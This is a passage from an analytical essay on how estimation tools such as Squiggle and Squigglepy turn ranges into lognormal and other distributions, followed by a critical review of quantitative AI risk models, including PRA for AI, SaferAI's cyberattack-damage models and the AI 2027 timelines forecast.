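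The third tool, *Squigglepy*, is a Python package written mainly by Peter Wildeford and supported by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Here "to" again gives a 90% interval, but two of the examples have lower bounds of −0.01 and 0, which no lognormal can have. For such ranges, the package uses a normal distribution unless the user names a different one. A tiny change in the lower bound can therefore change the result completely, as the table shows for ranges that end at 3.

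| Lower bound | Distribution | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | Lognormal | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | Lognormal | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | Lognormal | 0.055 | 1.06 |
| 0.000001 | Lognormal | 0.0017 | 50 |

Replacing a lower bound of 0 with 0.001 to avoid negative values lowers the median by a factor of 27. Lowering the bound further, to express that the quantity could be negligible, eventually raises the mean to many times the upper bound. This happens because the upper bound stays at the 95th percentile, so widening the lognormal also extends its upper tail.

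### The reasons the developers give

An older version of the Squiggle documentation explains the shorthand in one sentence, on the grounds that lognormal distributions "are commonly used in practice". The shorthand is also convenient. *What is estimational programming*, a post that introduces Squiggle to forum readers, compares one line of Squiggle with 15 lines of Python that produce the same distribution from the range 0.75 to 0.9. Most of the Python converts two percentiles into a mean and a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale and plots the result.

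QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)* describes Squiggle as a language for situations with very little data, in which people would estimate all or most of the variables intuitively. Its developer, who had earlier co-founded Guesstimate, thought an odd and long-standing cultural bias against openly intuitive estimates might be one reason nobody had built such a language before.

None of these accounts mentions nuclear risk assessment. QURI traces the syntax to Guesstimate and to Foretold, a forecasting platform, and the introduction to Squiggle compares the language with commercial risk software such as Crystal Ball and @Risk. The similarity to the 1975 procedure could easily have arisen independently. Someone who has only a low and a high value needs a distribution that two numbers determine, and the lognormal is the obvious candidate for a positive quantity that is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

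However, common use is a poor reason to choose the lognormal. EpiX Analytics, a risk consultancy, considers it often reasonable for a quantity that someone can estimate to within a factor of two or an order of magnitude. But the firm also notes in its reference guide that the distribution is common partly because it is easy to fit, so its popularity in a field may only show that it was convenient. This may also be true of its use in the nuclear data banks, whose compilers cited earlier uses of the lognormal as a precedent.

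### Which inputs drive the result

The standard demonstration for both Squiggle and squigglepy estimates the number of piano tuners in New York. Like many cost-effectiveness models, it multiplies and divides a few uncertain quantities, and all its inputs are visible. The model multiplies the city's population by the share of people who own a piano, then divides by the number of pianos per tuner.

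| Input | Range | Error factor | Share of the variance on a log scale | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.1 to 8.4 million | 1.02 | Under 0.1% | × 1.00 |
| Share of people with a piano | 0.2% to 1% | 2.2 | 20% | × 1.13 |
| Pianos per tuner | 2,000 to 50,000 | 5 | 80% | × 1.61 |

The result has a median of 3.7 tuners, a mean of 6.7 and a 90% range of 0.6 to 22. The last column shows how much each input's uncertainty raises the mean above the median. Halving the logarithmic width of the range for pianos per tuner would remove 60% of the variance, but better census figures would not improve the estimate.

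Rethink Priorities gives no source for any of the ranges, which is normal in a demonstration, but the upper end of the range that matters most, 50,000 pianos per tuner, seems far too high. A tuner who services four pianos a day for 250 days a year services 1,000 a year. At that rate, each piano would be tuned every two years if there were 2,000 pianos per tuner, and every 50 years if there were 50,000. The true number of tuners is therefore probably well above the model's median.

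If an analyst replaces each input with its mean, including the mean of about 16,100 pianos per tuner, the model gives 2.6 tuners, less than half the correct mean of 6.7. The error arises because the model divides by pianos per tuner, and the mean of 1/X is larger than 1 divided by the mean of X. For a lognormal, the ratio is exp(σ²). Cost-effectiveness models often divide by an uncertain cost or number of people, so an analyst has to average the final results instead of the inputs.

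The input in *What is estimational programming*, "transfer efficiency", has a much narrower range. It is apparently the share of a charity's spending that reaches the recipients, and its range of 0.75 to 0.9 has an error factor of only 1.1. For inputs like this one, the choice of distribution makes little practical difference. The lognormal's mean is 0.823, against 0.825 for a normal distribution with the same range. About one lognormal sample in 5,000 exceeds 1, which is impossible for a share but has no visible effect on the answer.

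The demonstration also forecasts the city's population, with annual growth of −0.01 to 0.05. Because the lower bound is negative, the distribution is a normal, with a mean of 2% and a 14% chance that the city shrinks. The comment beside the range gives it as −1% to +4%, although the upper bound in the code is 5%. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the code shows the range, which is an advantage over a model published with only its conclusions.

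### A probability entered as 0.001 to 0.5

Wide ranges cause more trouble when the quantity is a probability. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a chance of between 0.1% and 50% and types "0.001 to 0.5" into Squiggle. The error factor is √500, or about 22, and σ is 1.89. The median is 0.022 and the mean is 0.133, about six times the median. About 2.2% of the samples exceed 1.

Samples above 1, which are impossible for a probability, contribute 45% of the mean. Half of the mean comes from values above 0.79, the top 3% of the distribution. An analyst who chose 0.5 as a high value may have no view about whether 0.9 is much less likely than 0.6, but the model's expected value depends on it.

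The mean is also unstable from run to run. According to Guesstimate's *Distributions*, the software draws 5,000 samples for its distribution functions. With this range, the mean of 5,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.011, or 8% of the mean. With the 1,000 samples that Rethink Priorities uses in its examples, the standard error is 19%.

An analyst can remove the impossible values in two ways, which give different answers. Squiggle's truncation function discards the samples outside the limits. Squigglepy's clipping function moves them to the nearest limit, so every value above 1 becomes 1. The table compares the truncated and clipped distributions with two others that have the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the original range.

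| Distribution | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal as entered | 0.022 | 0.133 | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, values above 1 moved to 1 | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, values above 1 discarded | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| Beta | 0.085 | 0.147 | 0.50 |
| Normal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Discarding the impossible samples lowers the mean by 44% and the 95th percentile to 0.36, so the distribution no longer matches the range the analyst entered. Clipping them to 1 keeps the range but implies a 2.2% chance that the event is certain, which the analyst probably does not believe.

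The beta distribution has no values above 1, but its mean is slightly higher than the original lognormal's. It puts more probability in the middle of the range, and its median is almost four times as high. The normal, which a Guesstimate user could select for the same text, has a median of 0.25 and puts about 5% of its probability below zero. All of these distributions except the truncated lognormal match the analyst's two numbers exactly. Those numbers don't determine whether a typical value is nearer 2%, 8% or 25%, so the analyst has to decide.

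*Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, Vivarium Research's guidance for health modellers, suggests a lognormal for positive, unbounded quantities when the published central value is close to the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. A probability fails the first condition because it has an upper limit. To check the second, the analyst would have to name a central value before seeing the software's output. If they say 10%, then regardless of what happens above 1, the lognormal is wrong because 10% is not close to the geometric mean.

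Using a beta takes more work in Squiggle, which accepts its two shape parameters or its mean and standard deviation but has no shorthand for percentiles. An analyst cannot reuse the lognormal's mean of 0.133 and standard deviation of 0.78, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.34. The analyst has to find the parameters of the beta in the table, about 0.53 and 3.1, by trial and error.

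Guesstimate also lets users enter counts, which is easier for people who can think in those terms. Typing "1 of 5" gives a beta distribution centred around 0.2, and "200 of 1000" gives a much narrower one around the same value. A beta with parameters 1 and 4, for instance, has a 90% range of 0.013 to 0.53, while one with parameters 200 and 800 has a range of 0.18 to 0.22. This is a sensible way to enter an observed record, but for an event that has never happened, the analyst would have to invent the counts.

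### Inputs that vary together

A model built from separate ranges treats them as independent unless the modeler specifies otherwise. QURI warned in 2020 that when Squiggle combined two distributions by sampling, it assumed they were "perfectly independent". In another squigglepy example, a business has 100 to 500 customers who each bring in $10 to $50. If the two ranges are independent, the median revenue is $5,000, the mean is about $6,350 and the 95th percentile is $15,600.

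Customers and revenue per customer are probably not independent. If a higher price drives customers away, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities is −0.5, the mean falls to about $5,640 and the 95th percentile to $11,200. If a popular product attracts more customers and each spends more, and the correlation is +0.5, the mean is $7,160 and the 95th percentile is $20,200. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make a result too high or too low, and the error is larger in the tail than in the mean.

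Squigglepy has a function for setting such correlations, but choosing a value is harder than entering it. An analyst who has guessed two ranges has even less evidence about the correlation between them, and leaving it at zero is also a guess.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a variable keeps the same sampled value each time it appears in a model. *Folk Wisdom*, a set of practical notes for people who write such models in the programming language C, gives an example from Squiggle. A user defines a as "1 to 10", b as 2 × a, and c as b/a. In ordinary algebra c is 2. But if the software draws new samples of a each time the variable appears, c has a median of 2, a mean of 3.3 and a 90% range of 0.4 to 10. The notes call this code ambiguous in both Squiggle and squigglepy. In the Arkansas fault trees, by contrast, the coupling groups made clear which values had to move together.

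### Whether a personal 90% range contains 90%

All three tools assume that the user's range covers 90% of the probability. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical case in which a range could be unreliable. Someone with several point estimates of a car's fuel efficiency can easily average them, but it is less clear how to turn them into an interval without "a heavy dose of personal bias".

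A reader replied that the post's author could combine the estimates into a mixture, smooth them into a curve, choose a distribution by judgement, or fit a lognormal with the lowest and highest estimates as the ends of an interval of chosen coverage. All four are reasonable, but the last requires a judgement about the coverage instead of the range. The 1975 group made the same choice when it decided that its plotted ranges covered 90%.

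The software lets users change the coverage. Squigglepy has an option for 80% intervals, and QURI's *Squiggle 0.7.0* added inputs for the 10th and 90th percentiles and for the 25th and 75th after users asked for them. For the probability of 0.001 to 0.5, the choice of coverage matters a great deal if the analyst does not truncate the lognormal's tail.

| The range covers | Samples above 1 | Mean | Mean after discarding values above 1 |
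|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8% | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 5.9% | 0.42 | 0.088 |
| 50% | 20% | 908 | 0.089 |

An analyst who corrected for the overconfidence that Britton and colleagues describe would use the last row and calculate a mean probability of 908. If the analyst discards values above 1, the same correction raises the mean only from 0.075 to 0.089. Truncation changes the stated range, but it makes the mean far less sensitive to a mistake about the range's coverage. This works only because a probability has a natural maximum. For a cost, a number of deaths or a failure rate, the analyst has to choose the largest credible value.

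Training could reduce overconfidence, and analysts can test themselves for it by giving 90% ranges for quantities whose true values they can then look up. Ten questions are too few to detect overconfidence reliably. An analyst whose ranges contain the true value 90% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least eight right, but one whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 42, the first analyst passes 94% of the time and the second about 2%. Squiggle includes a scoring function that compares the whole distribution with the true value, which uses more information than counting how many ranges contain it.

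Passing such a test is good evidence that estimates on similar questions are reliable, but much weaker evidence that estimates of the chance of an unprecedented event are. For the same reason, Lewis and colleagues did not take accurate odds on horse races as reassurance about estimates for pressure vessels.

Even perfect 90% coverage does not show that the mean of a wide lognormal is accurate. The test counts how many true values fall outside the ranges, but not how far outside. An estimator who misses one time in ten on average gets the same score whether every miss is just above the upper bound or a hundred times above it. With an error factor of 22, half of the mean comes from the top 3% of the distribution, and 100 test questions with ranges that wide would include only about three true values in that region.

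The usual defence of intuitive ranges is that the alternative is a single intuitive number, which hides the uncertainty. That is a good argument for stating a range, but it doesn't settle which distribution the software should fit to that range. Nuclear analysts could at least correct a poor prior later by updating it with a plant's record. A reader of *Squiggle early access*, another forum post, asked what Squiggle added to established statistical languages such as Stan and PyMC3, which specialise in learning from data. Squiggle's documentation lists the lack of Bayesian inference as a weakness, so a user who gets new evidence usually has to work out a revised range elsewhere and type it in.

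## Input distributions in quantitative AI risk models

Users of Squiggle or Guesstimate can enter a range without explaining it. Three teams that published quantitative AI models in 2025 listed their inputs and gave reasons for many of them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) presents a procedure for estimating the harms that a general-purpose AI system could cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, in a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI could do the work of programmers at a leading AI company. It accompanied AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress.

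| | PRA for AI | Cyberattack models | AI 2027 timelines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Likelihood and severity of each harm | Attackers, attacks per attacker, chance of success, damage | Ability required, pace of progress, months to close each remaining gap |
| Distributions | None, only bands | Beta for probabilities, PERT for quantities | Mostly lognormal |
| Who supplied the values | The assessors | Nine experts for one scenario, a language model for the others | The forecasters themselves |
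| What a range means | The estimate lies somewhere in the band | Lowest and highest plausible values, with the expert's own confidence level | 10th to 90th percentile |
| How the inputs combine | Assessors combine the steps, and a fixed table gives a risk level | Monte Carlo, one expert at a time | Monte Carlo, with correlated gaps |

### Tenfold bands

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted nuclear and aerospace methods to AI systems, which have few failure records and which engineers cannot divide into components with known failure rates. An assessor describes a chain of events from a feature of the system, such as its knowledge of software vulnerabilities, to a harm. The assessor then assigns the harm one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten in probability; level 7, for example, runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

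The AI procedure uses probability bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would suggest precision that no assessor has. A fixed width also spares assessors from having to estimate a separate uncertainty for every number. The 1975 study group rounded its ranges to half powers of ten but let their width vary with the component. In the AI procedure, nearly every band is about as wide as a lognormal 90% range with an error factor of 3, whether the estimate comes from hundreds of tests or from one person's guess.

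That width is too small when a scenario has several uncertain steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If each lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which covers three likelihood levels. Errors in the three steps may partly cancel. If each band is the 90% range of an independent lognormal, the product's 90% range still covers a factor of 54. An assessor who records one level for the whole scenario therefore understates the uncertainty.

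When assessors in a team disagree, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates, and then keep the highest. The workbook that accompanies the procedure also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in a group. Wisakanto and colleagues chose these rules to avoid underestimating risks. But if five assessors make independent estimates that scatter around the right answer with an error factor of 3, the highest will typically be about twice the right answer. With an error factor of 10, it will be about five times the right answer. A larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system. One NRC guide had the same bias because it kept the higher of two published failure rates.

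### Beta and PERT distributions for cyberattacks

Each of Murray and colleagues' models estimates annual economic damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. They divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. They first estimated the factors for a world without useful AI assistance, using sources such as police and government reports, security companies' data and case studies. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task in one of two cybersecurity benchmarks.

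Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to estimate the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For every factor and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The ranges can therefore have different confidence levels, such as 70% for one expert and 90% for another. This improves on software that assumes every range is a 90% interval, although the experts' stated confidence can also be wrong.

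Murray and colleagues could not compare the ranges with true values, so they tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the group was right. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some apparently took little account of how far they were from their colleagues.

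They fitted beta distributions to the probabilities. For the other factors they used the PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value. They used the expert's best guess as m and computed the values of a and b that best matched the expert's range.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 attackers, and they are 90% confident that the number is between 10 and 1,000. The table compares the lognormal for that range with a PERT that matches the best guess and the upper end.

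| | Lognormal | PERT |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 10 | 38 |
| Most likely value | 14 | 100 |
| Median | 100 | 330 |
| Mean | 270 | 400 |
| 95th percentile | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum | None | 2,000 |

The PERT has no extreme tail, so values far above anything the expert mentioned cannot dominate the result. But it can't represent the expert's low values. In this example, even with a minimum of zero, its 5th percentile is almost four times too high. A lognormal matches both ends but puts the most likely value at 14 instead of 100. Neither distribution fits all three of the expert's numbers, and the fit has to be a compromise when the range covers two orders of magnitude.

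In each Monte Carlo trial, Murray and colleagues took all the factors from a single expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI would double each of the four factors and another thinks it would change none of them. If each trial uses one expert, the risk is either 16 times as high or unchanged, and the average is 8.5 times the original risk. If a trial could mix factors from both experts, the average would be 1.5⁴, or about 5 times the original. Their method keeps each expert's generally optimistic or pessimistic estimates about AI together, much as a coupling group kept similar components together in the Arkansas fault trees. The method does not account for an error that all nine experts share.

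Asking experts for thousands of values would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. For the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model's estimates implied, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated specialists' answers also varied less than the real experts' did. All five sets of answers came from one model and so were not independent, which probably makes the ranges for the eight other scenarios too narrow, even though a human expert checked for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

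### Lognormal ranges in the AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In one method, they extrapolated the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes 80% of the time. In the other method, which Lifland trusted more, they estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the months needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work.

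Most inputs were given as 80% ranges and fitted with lognormals. For a range from L to U, the standard deviation of the input's logarithm is σ = ln(U/L)/2.563, because the 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution are each 1.282 standard deviations from its mean.

Lifland explained in writing how he set the width of his range for the step from small to large codebases. He started from two doublings of task size at three months each, then halved the resulting six months because the other properties of the task would stay the same. He then wrote, "I add a factor of 6 on each side", which gave a range of 0.5 to 18 months. A factor of 6 at the 10th and 90th percentiles is equivalent to an error factor of 10 at the 5th and 95th, the same as for the Reactor Safety Study's diesel generators. Lifland checked the range only against his intuition. Jurkovic gave the same range for the same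 reasons.

Lifland combined three ranges to estimate how long the step to working without automatic feedback would take. He estimated that removing one source of feedback would add 1 to 18 months, that this was 5% to 50% of the whole problem, and that 10% to 50% of the work would remain after the earlier steps. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and adopted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. The lognormal formulas give exactly this range if 5% to 50% is converted to a multiplier of 2 to 20. Lifland's text has a multiplier of 2 to 10, which would give about 0.7 to 27 months. The published range therefore appears to be correct and the explanation appears to contain an error. Readers can find the error only because he wrote down the steps.

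The forecasters disagreed more about the medians than about the method. The model adds six gaps, each with its own lognormal distribution. Lifland's medians for these gaps total about 25 months, Jurkovic's about 17, and those from two professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch about 62. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median date as January 2032 within the model and November 2033 after allowing for other considerations. Lifland's median within the model was 2028.

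Adding medians also underestimates the total. The means of Lifland's six distributions add up to 68 months, almost three times the sum of the medians. The model samples the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, on the grounds that the difficulties of acquiring these abilities are probably related, and the resulting median total is about 30 months. The correlation doesn't change the mean, but it makes very short and very long totals more likely. These are months at the 2024 pace of progress, before the model accounts for AI speeding up research.

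### When the curve matters more than the range

Lifland's widest range is for the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. His median is 10 years of human work, and his 80% range is 1 month to 1,200 years. A lognormal fitted to these figures has an error factor of about 470 and a mean of more than 10,000 years. Such a mean would make the result meaningless in a model of deaths or costs. Here the extreme tail has little effect, because the forecast depends on how many times the horizon must double, and that number grows with the logarithm of the required horizon.

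How much the range matters then depends on the assumed growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that become slower. If the initial doubling time is T and each doubling takes a fraction α less time, n doublings take

T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α.

The table uses a starting horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

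| Horizon required | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's uncertainty about the required horizon shifts the result by more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but by about a year if each doubling is shorter than the last. In the second case, an unlimited number of doublings takes only T/α, or 45 months, so widening the horizon's range without limit would hardly change the result.

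titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, made this property a central objection. titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, pointed out that on this curve the horizon becomes infinite after a few years even if it starts at a nanosecond. titotal found the authors' reasons for the curve weak and noted that at least one of them, about companies releasing models sooner after training, implied slower progress. The authors later accepted that the argument was mistaken.

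The critique raised few objections to the lognormal sampling, but it identified two inputs that had no distribution. One was the starting horizon of 15 minutes, a minor omission because doubling or halving it changes the answer by only one doubling, or about 4.5 months. The other was the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. For a required horizon of 10 years, the formula gives 51 months at 5%, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. This 23-month difference is larger than the one produced by Lifland's whole range for the required horizon.

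Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and found that AI would reach their target score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation did not use this result directly. It used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" these ranges. The curve would have been weak evidence anyway, because they assumed its upper limit instead of estimating it from the scores. Their distribution for the limit was a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, which leaves only a 2% chance that scores level off below the target.

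titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the past about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. No set of ranges for the parameters of one curve would reveal this disagreement. The Lewis report had raised a similar problem in 1978, when it found that much of the uncertainty in reactor risk lay outside the component failure rates.

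### The authors' reply and revisions

Lifland replied under titotal's post, also on behalf of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027. He acknowledged several mistakes and offered titotal $500 in thanks, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. He first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, then added that they plausibly could. He also considered the model the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one. titotal declined to propose an alternative because it would probably be just as unreliable. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places.

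Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to another critic. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the RE-Bench method. A new treatment of diminishing returns to research had the largest effect, adding 13 months to the first median and 8 to the second. Giving the 10% figure a distribution added only about one month to each, which is no more than the error in his simulations. The form of the equations clearly affected the central forecast more than the missing uncertainty did. Leaving out that uncertainty may still have done harm, because a distribution can widen while its median stays the same. The authors later found a programming error in the original model that had made the median about nine months too early.

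At the end of 2025 they replaced the model with a new one. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author assigns weights to three methods of estimating when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, and the model combines the results. The weights are still judgements, but they let the authors express doubt about the method as well as its inputs. The authors also estimate that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At 80%, two years of predicted progress would take two and a half years. This is a useful check on the scenario, but one comparison cannot show whether the model's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

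### Sorting AI inputs by their evidence

These models apply one family of distributions to inputs supported by very different evidence. An analyst could instead choose a method for each input based on the observations available for it.

Some inputs describe events that testers can repeat. When an AI system attempts a task many times, the analyst can count the successes and trials. This is the same kind of record as a pump's starts on demand, so a beta distribution is suitable for the probability of success. If a company records serious incidents over many hours of use, a gamma distribution can describe the incident rate. In both cases, the analyst can update the estimate with new results, provided the system and the conditions stay the same.

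Other inputs have several published values that disagree, as component failure rates did in 1975. For the doubling time of AI's time horizon, Lifland and Jurkovic had estimates of about 7 months from METR's data for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from the data since 2024, and 2.5 months from another coding benchmark. They chose a median of about 4.5 months and a range of 2.5 to 9 months. A lognormal is reasonable here, but the sources are not independent, because the 3.5-month figure comes from part of the data behind the 7-month figure, and they also measure different things. titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated the current doubling time when the long-term one is required for a long forecast, and widening the range does not resolve that objection.

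The cost of running AI is a similar case. Lifland cited estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. These factors differ a hundredfold, but the model's input is the time it takes for the cost to fall thirtyfold, which is about 19 months at the slowest rate and 6 months at the fastest. The analyst should express the uncertainty in months, where it is only a factor of three.

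Some inputs depend entirely on judgement because nobody has observed them, such as how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, or how often a particular AI capability leads to a disaster. Lifland also allowed 1 to 30 months for gaps that he had not identified. A lognormal may summarise a forecaster's beliefs about such a quantity, but no data support its shape. Running the model separately at the low and high ends shows whether the answer depends on the guess. It is also more informative to report each forecaster's results separately, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, because an average would hide the almost fourfold difference between 17 and 62 months.

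Murray and colleagues' models combine several kinds of evidence. Test results establish what an AI system can do, published crime data supply many of the baseline values, and experts judge how the system's abilities would change an attack. If an analyst gives all the inputs the same kind of distribution, readers can't tell which ones rest on observations.

### Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack

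In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly tested whether AI models could complete an attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

With the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure, the mean success rate is 3.5/11 for the first version and 6.5/11 for the newer one.

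| Record | Posterior | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 3 of 10 | beta(3.5, 7.5) | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Newer version, 6 of 10 | beta(6.5, 4.5) | 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Pooled as one system, 9 of 20 | beta(9.5, 11.5) | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.63 |

Pooling the attempts gives the narrowest range, but the pooled rate is probably too high for the first version and too low for the newer one, which is the one that matters to an analyst assessing current risks.

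A statistical test would have given no reason against pooling the two versions' results. If both had the same success rate and there were nine successes in total, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The NRC's analysts pooled plants when they saw no sign of differences between them, and an analyst who followed that rule would pool these results too. The reason to keep them separate is that the developer had changed the system, which the counts alone don't show. A given model of pump stays much the same for years, whereas a new version of an AI system can appear within months, and neither set of results would directly measure its success rate. The older version's results might still serve as a weak prior for the newer one, but the analyst would have to judge how much weight to give them.

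Making more than ten attempts on this network would narrow the uncertainty ranges for success on it, but wouldn't show how much success varies between networks.

The success rate in the test also differs from the rate of successful attacks after release. Real targets have different software, and their staff may notice an intruder and respond. The developer may block harmful requests, and many users will never make any. Criminals also choose their targets and can try repeatedly. If the newer version's success rate were exactly 0.59, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 93% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty that ten tests leave about the rate, which is the same for all three attempts, lowers this only to 91%, so the number of attempts matters far more than that uncertainty.

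The step from the test to the real world can account for most of the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose an expert thinks the success rate against real companies is between 5% and 50% of the rate in the test, and the analyst treats this as a lognormal 90% range. This range would account for about 87% of the variance of the real-world rate on a logarithmic scale, and the test results for only 13%. A hundred more attempts on the same test network would barely improve the estimate. The analyst would learn more from tests on networks more like the real targets, or from records of actual attacks.

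### Whether explicit ranges give guesses too much authority

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", which is hard to do when an assessment calls a risk "high" or "moderate". The AI 2027 dispute supports this argument. titotal could show that the growth curve mattered more than the starting horizon because the forecast's inputs and code were public. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier test of the same code, which set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Neither test would have been possible if the forecast had consisted only of a date. Lifland's wide ranges were also more informative than his medians, since his April 2025 range with the RE-Bench method ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

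titotal's objection is that most readers do not examine the inputs. They see graphs, simulations and pages of research, and assume that the results come from strong evidence. titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise but opposed "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research", especially when people base life decisions on them. A Monte Carlo simulation can add to this impression. It may run thousands of trials, but if the inputs are guesses, the smooth curve at the end only shows what the guesses imply together.

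One graph from AI 2027 supports the objection somewhat. It showed an accelerating time horizon, and two of the scenario's authors later shared versions of it with new test results added, as weak evidence for their prediction. titotal found that the curve had not come from the timelines model. Lifland confirmed that it was meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after comparing it with actual simulations he agreed that it was not representative. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks of its release, and few of them probably checked the curve against the code.

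The forecast now includes a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which its authors consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands to try to prevent false precision, but their procedure still ends in a single risk level from 0 to 9, which a reader can quote without the reasoning behind it. Neither bands nor disclaimers show readers which inputs came from data. A table that marks each input as measured, drawn from several sources or guessed would show this, and it would take little extra work for a team that has already written down its reasons.
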